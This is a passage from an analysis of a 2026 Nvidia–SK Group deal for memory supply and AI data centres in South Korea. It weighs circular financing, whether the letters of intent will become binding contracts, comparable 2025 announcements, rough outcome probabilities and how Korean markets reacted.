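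The best reply is that Nvidia's support is still small beside its sales. Its revenue was $212 billion in the last six of those nine months alone, and many of its largest customers are cloud companies that can pay from their own profits. GPUs are also scarce, so if a customer with Nvidia's backing dropped out today, another would probably take its place. This argument will be weaker in fiscal 2029, when the Ohio guarantee starts to take effect and supply may have caught up with demand.

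SK hynix gave a different answer on its July earnings call, describing some large technology companies' data-centre leasing businesses as a way to start earning money from AI infrastructure they had already built, 박 and 권 reported. It added that more efficient AI models would let the same equipment serve more users. These are reasons to expect AI data centres to earn more and need less support from suppliers. But SK hynix did not show that the customers could have bought their equipment without that support.

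### Is the SK deal circular?

Nvidia's memory purchases and SK Telecom's purchases of Nvidia systems are ordinary trade unless one side could not buy without the other's money. A carmaker may buy steel from a company that buys its trucks, and that trade is not circular if each would have bought anyway.

Nvidia would probably have bought the memory anyway, since SK Telecom's data centres would use only 2–3% of it in the five-year case. Nvidia's payments would also go to SK hynix, which cannot easily pass the money to SK Telecom.

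Several things would change this assessment:

- Nvidia invests in SK Hyper, lends to it or guarantees its debts.
- Nvidia agrees to rent the capacity itself if SK Telecom cannot find customers.
- The contracts make Nvidia's memory orders conditional on SK Telecom's purchases of GPUs, or the reverse.
- SK hynix uses its income from Nvidia to fund or guarantee the data centres.
- The main tenant pays its rent with money from Nvidia.

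There is no public evidence of the first four. Nvidia may have offered SK Telecom priority access to Vera Rubin systems partly to secure its memory supply, but that access does not help SK Telecom pay for them. Some of SK hynix's supply contracts include customer deposits, so money moves from buyer to supplier, the opposite of circular financing.

NAVER's project comes closer to circular financing, because Nvidia plans to invest in a company that will buy its GPUs. But Nvidia's investment depends on NAVER first raising far more money from other investors and lenders, who must decide that the project is worth funding. If Nvidia made SK Telecom a similar offer, it would matter how much of the money came from outsiders who sell nothing to the project.

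Circular financing is harder to rule out among the tenants. SK Telecom and Nvidia have both invested in Anthropic, which has a data-centre agreement with SK Telecom. If Anthropic rented the Nvidia systems, some of its investors' money could return to them as rent and GPU sales. This would be a minor concern if Anthropic could easily pay the rent from its revenue, but a serious one if it needed new investment from Nvidia.

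SK hynix's memory sales are already exposed to circular financing outside South Korea, because Nvidia will need some of the memory for customers it supports financially. For example, if SK hynix supplied half the HBM4 and low-power DRAM for the first 4.25 gigawatts at the Ohio site, it would sell about $18 billion of memory at Bernstein's June prices, more than it could expect to sell in total for SK Telecom's 2 gigawatts.

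## How likely are the letters of intent to become contracts?

SK hynix and Nvidia probably already have a binding contract for some of the memory. SK Telecom will probably buy Nvidia systems for a small first AI factory, but it is unlikely to sign firm contracts for the full 2 gigawatts before 2028 because it needs tenants and loans first.

### What a letter of intent binds the parties to

Companies sign a letter of intent when they agree on the outline of a deal but have not settled its terms. The missing terms might include how many memory stacks Nvidia must buy each quarter, what it pays, and what SK hynix owes if it delivers late. Until they settle such terms in a definitive agreement, usually neither can sue the other for refusing to buy or sell.

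Some clauses of a letter of intent can still be binding. Companies often promise to keep each other's information secret, or not to negotiate with anyone else for a few months. They may also promise to negotiate in good faith, so that neither can demand terms that contradict the outline. Nvidia and SK Group have not published their letters, so outsiders cannot tell whether they made such promises.

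American courts look at what the parties wrote and how they behaved, whatever the document is called. In January 1984 the oil company Pennzoil reached an outline agreement to buy part of Getty Oil, but Texaco bought Getty before the parties had signed a final contract. A Texas jury decided that Getty had already bound itself to Pennzoil, and awarded Pennzoil $10.5 billion against Texaco, which later settled for $3 billion. In another case, the drug company SIGA promised PharmAthene that it would negotiate a licence in good faith along the lines of a term sheet marked "non binding", then demanded terms far more favourable to itself. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld an award of $113 million to PharmAthene for lost profit.

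South Korea's Supreme Court held in 2003 that a party may owe compensation if it leads another to expect a contract and then breaks off talks without good reason. The compensation covers only losses from relying on that expectation. If Nvidia walked away and Korean law applied, SK Telecom might recover some of its design costs, but not the profit it hoped to make from a 2-gigawatt cloud. The companies have not said which country's law governs the letters.

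In the July release, SK hynix included a notice that no part of it should "be relied upon in connection with, any contract, commitment, or investment decision". This is weak evidence that the letters will not become contracts, because the notice covers the press release rather than the letters, and companies use similar wording when they announce signed contracts, to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. NVIDIA also listed its expectations about the partnership with SK Telecom among its forward-looking statements, which it does not guarantee.

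Both companies added that they would not update these statements unless the law required it, so they may never announce it if the plan shrinks.

The Korea Exchange requires listed companies to report any single supply contract worth more than a small percentage of their annual sales. Samsung filed such a report in July 2025 for a 22.8 trillion won contract to manufacture chips. It didn't name the customer, which turned out to be Tesla. But a five-year framework that leaves volumes and prices for later might not count as a supply contract under this rule, so SK hynix could have a serious agreement with Nvidia without reporting it.

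### What became of similar announcements

Nvidia, SK and OpenAI took part in three comparable announcements within six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

| Announcement | Promise | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, 22 September 2025 | At least 10 GW of Nvidia systems; Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion | Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in February, and in August signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio site |
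| OpenAI with Samsung and SK, 1 October 2025 | Memory from up to 900,000 wafers a month; two data centres in South Korea | SK was developing its data centre; the size of any memory orders is unclear |
| Nvidia and South Korea, 31 October 2025 | Over 260,000 GPUs for the government and four companies | The government had funded the first 13,000; SK's first phase was not due until late 2027 |

Nvidia and OpenAI hoped to finish the details of their letter within weeks. Nvidia planned to invest in stages as OpenAI brought each gigawatt into use, so the $100 billion depended on a building programme that OpenAI had not yet financed. That November, Nvidia warned shareholders that it might never reach a definitive agreement. It made the smaller investment as part of a wider OpenAI funding round. Huang said in March 2026 that investing the full $100 billion was probably no longer possible because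 OpenAI was preparing to list its shares.

OpenAI kept using Nvidia's chips even though the two companies reduced Nvidia's direct investment and changed how it would support OpenAI. Alongside the February investment, OpenAI announced plans to use 5 gigawatts of Vera Rubin capacity. The August guarantee also gave Nvidia the right to supply chips for the Ohio site.

OpenAI's letters with SK and Samsung most closely resemble the July deal, since they also combined memory with Korean data centres. SK said that 900,000 wafers a month was more than twice the capacity of the whole HBM industry at the time. South Korean officials said the data centres would start at only 20 megawatts. On the day Chey signed with Nvidia, nearly ten months after the letters, he was still discussing cooperation on memory and infrastructure with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (박, 2026, *SK, 엔비디아·MS 등과 AI 동맹 확대…7500억달러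 인프라 협력*). OpenAI could be among the customers that have signed long-term agreements with SK hynix. It also gets memory indirectly, inside the Nvidia systems it uses.

NVIDIA (2025) reached the total of 260,000 GPUs by adding the plans of five buyers: about 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai, and 60,000 for NAVER. These figures were imprecise from the start. In its press release, Nvidia gave "over 50,000" for Samsung and SK, but Martin wrote "up to 50,000" in *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*, a post on Nvidia's blog, and elsewhere in the post gave a maximum of 60,000 for SK.

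The government's first 13,000 GPUs were the most certain part of Nvidia's announcement, but only 5% of the total. The government had already set aside money for them and chosen three cloud companies to install them before the announcement. NAVER's plan has since grown, and its Sejong site alone is now meant to hold about 100,000 GPUs, although NAVER still has to raise most of the money.

Plans were firmest when a buyer had already approved money for a modest first batch. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI depended on sites that still needed financing, and it shrank. The memory half of the SK deal looks fairly safe because Nvidia already buys SK hynix's memory and has the cash to buy more. SK Telecom's 2-gigawatt plan looks less certain, more like OpenAI's 10-gigawatt plan.

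Three cases prove very little. Suppose that all three count as successes because the parties kept working together, and that every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The estimated chance that the next such deal also survives is then:

(3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = **80%**

But the 95% range for the underlying success rate runs from about 40% to 99%. Even that is too narrow, because the calculation treats the cases as independent. The same few companies made all three announcements during the same boom, so a single slump could stop them all. The cases also provide almost no evidence about whether a deal will reach its full advertised size, since only Nvidia's investment in OpenAI has had a clear outcome.

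### How firm is the memory half?

The best evidence of a firm commitment is SK hynix's October statement that it had settled 2027 HBM volumes and prices with its main customers. Nvidia is almost certainly one of them, because SK hynix could hardly plan a year of HBM production without knowing how much its largest HBM customer would take.

The evidence is less direct for the years after 2027. Nvidia's growing supply commitments and SK hynix's long-term agreements are both consistent with a multiyear contract between them, but neither company has confirmed its terms. They have little reason to let the arrangement lapse while HBM is scarce, because Nvidia needs the supply and SK hynix would lose a partner in designing future products.

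The main obstacle is the size of the deal. Nvidia is unlikely to sign a binding commitment now to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of memory from one company. Very little of its firm commitments to suppliers as of late July covered the years after January 2029, and it has not yet fixed how much HBM its next GPUs will carry. It will more probably commit to one or two years at a time within a looser five-year plan.

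### How firm is the data-centre half?

SK Telecom's gigawatt-scale sites still had no customer contracts or funding in November 2026. SK Hyper was also trying to secure land and customers in several places outside Ulsan, according to 안.

안's (2026) account of the earnings call, *SKT 3Q 영업익 5523억·1040% ↑*, does not mention the first AI factory, which is due in 2027. The factory could still open that year, before SK Hyper starts in 2029, because SK Telecom has smaller sites that could hold it. SK Horizon is building about 180 megawatts of new data centres in Ulsan and Seoul, according to 안. That is 9% of the planned 2 gigawatts, and other customers will use some of it.

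A 40-megawatt factory would need about 140 Vera Rubin racks, which would cost roughly $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion based on Bernstein's two price estimates. SK Telecom could afford that, especially with outside investors. Installing and testing the racks takes months, so the company would probably have to order them by the middle of 2027 to open the factory that year.

Racks for the full 2 gigawatts would cost about $53 billion to $65 billion. SK Telecom cannot responsibly order them before customers agree to rent the capacity. It could sell its stake in Anthropic, but that was worth only about $3.2 billion on 20 November, according to 성 (2026), in *SKT, 앤트로픽 상장 후 차익 매물⋯8%대 '급락'*. An analyst quoted in the article expected restrictions on selling the stake to last until mid-May 2027.

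Anthropic may be more useful as a tenant. On the day of the Nvidia signing, SK Telecom signed a preliminary agreement with Anthropic for a gigawatt-class data centre in South Korea, 박 reported. If Anthropic chose Nvidia systems, this one contract could turn half of the Nvidia plan into a real project. But Anthropic also uses chips designed by Amazon and Google, so SK Telecom could equip the data centre without buying many Nvidia GPUs.

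The probabilities below are rough judgements based on this evidence.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nvidia has firm orders for SK hynix's 2027 HBM | 95% |
| By the end of 2027, Nvidia has a binding SK hynix contract that runs into 2029 or later | 75% |
| By the end of 2027, Nvidia has bound itself to buy $400 billion of SK hynix memory | Under 5% |
| By the end of 2027, SK Telecom has ordered Nvidia systems for a first AI factory | 75% |
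| That factory opens in 2027 | 45% |
| By the end of 2027, SK Telecom has customer contracts for 1 GW of Nvidia systems | 20% |
| By the end of 2027, it has them for 2 GW | 5% |

SK Telecom could still build the sites later, even if the figure for 2027 is low. It hopes to sign its first customers by mid-2027, so even on its own schedule it would have little time to fill 2 gigawatts by the end of that year.

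### How investors reacted

The companies signed on a Friday in San Francisco, after the Korean market had closed for the week. Lee's *KOSPI ends slightly higher after intraday swings* (2026) and NewsTomato's *AI 호재 vs CXMT 변수…코스피, 혼조 속 상승 마감* (2026) reported on trading in Seoul on Monday 27 July, the first session after the signing. KOSPI is South Korea's main share index.

| Share or index | Change on 27 July | Relevant news |
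|---|---|---|
| NAVER | +8.43% | Nvidia to invest $1 billion for a 4.5% stake |
| SK hynix | +3.24% | The SK–Nvidia letters |
| Samsung Electronics | +1.80% | Memorandum with Broadcom |
| KOSPI | +0.97% | The whole summit |
| SK Square | −1.17% | Owns about a fifth of SK hynix |

SK hynix's rise was small by the standards of that week. The KOSPI had gained 4.40% on the Thursday, according to *AI 투자 훈풍에 코스피 4.4% 급등···코스피 7000선 회복* (선, 2026). The index then lost 5.72% on the Friday. On the Monday, SK hynix fell as low as 1,707,000 won before closing at 1,816,000, according to *‘슈퍼위크’ 첫날 6700선 사수한 코스피…널뛴 대형주, 7000선 회복 시험대* (정, 2026). Foreign investors sold about 2.9 trillion won more Korean shares than they bought.

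Other news affected prices that day. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, rose more than 500% above its offer price on its first day of trading in Shanghai. Lee Kyoung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities, said CXMT's plan to more than double capacity by 2030 had raised investors' hopes for the company, and that its listing had limited the rise in Korean chip shares. Easing tension between the United States and Iran helped the market.

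SK hynix, which has roughly 700 million shares, gained about 40 trillion won ($27 billion) in market value. In the five-year case, $400 billion of memory sales at its recent 80% operating margin would bring in $320 billion of profit before tax. If investors had believed all of this profit was new and certain, the shares should have risen much further. Many had probably expected large sales to Nvidia since June. They may also have doubted the figure, but one day's trading is not enough to separate the two explanations.

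NAVER's larger gain suggests that investors responded more strongly to a specific sum for a specific stake. The comparison is imperfect, though, because $1 billion matters more to NAVER, a much smaller company.

SK Telecom's shares rose as much as 9.96% on the morning of 8 June in response to the June announcement. They were still up about 2% at 10:30, although the KOSPI had fallen more than 8% in early trading, according to *폭락장서 치고 나간 SKT…엔비디아 협력에 장중 10% 급등* (서, 2026). By 20 November the shares were about a third below their price that June morning. This is weak evidence about the Nvidia plan, because they fell more than 8% on the morning of 20 November alone as investors took profits after Anthropic's stock market listing.

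### A real plan or a summit headline?

The sceptical case starts with the timing. Taipei Times' *Nvidia unveils S Korean deals* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the value of the deals Nvidia announced in June with SK hynix, SK Telecom and other Korean partners. Less than seven weeks later, SK and Nvidia valued a broadly similar partnership at more than $500 billion, without giving a breakdown. They did so in front of a president who wanted foreign backing for his megaprojects. Nvidia had also announced the 260,000 GPUs at a summit in South Korea.

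Other facts make contracts more likely. Nvidia and SK hynix have a long trading relationship and were already developing memory together. SK Telecom's board approved SK Hyper's budget the day before the signing, which a purely ceremonial event would not have required. Even if no court would enforce the public promise, Chey and Huang would both be embarrassed if nothing followed. SK Telecom can also use Nvidia's name when it approaches tenants and lenders.

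The summit probably determined when the companies signed and encouraged them to publish such a large total. It does not explain the memory trade, because Nvidia needs the memory with or without a summit. The sceptics have the better argument about the data centres. SK Telecom announced a much larger plan in July than in June, but in November it was still looking for the customers it would need for either plan.
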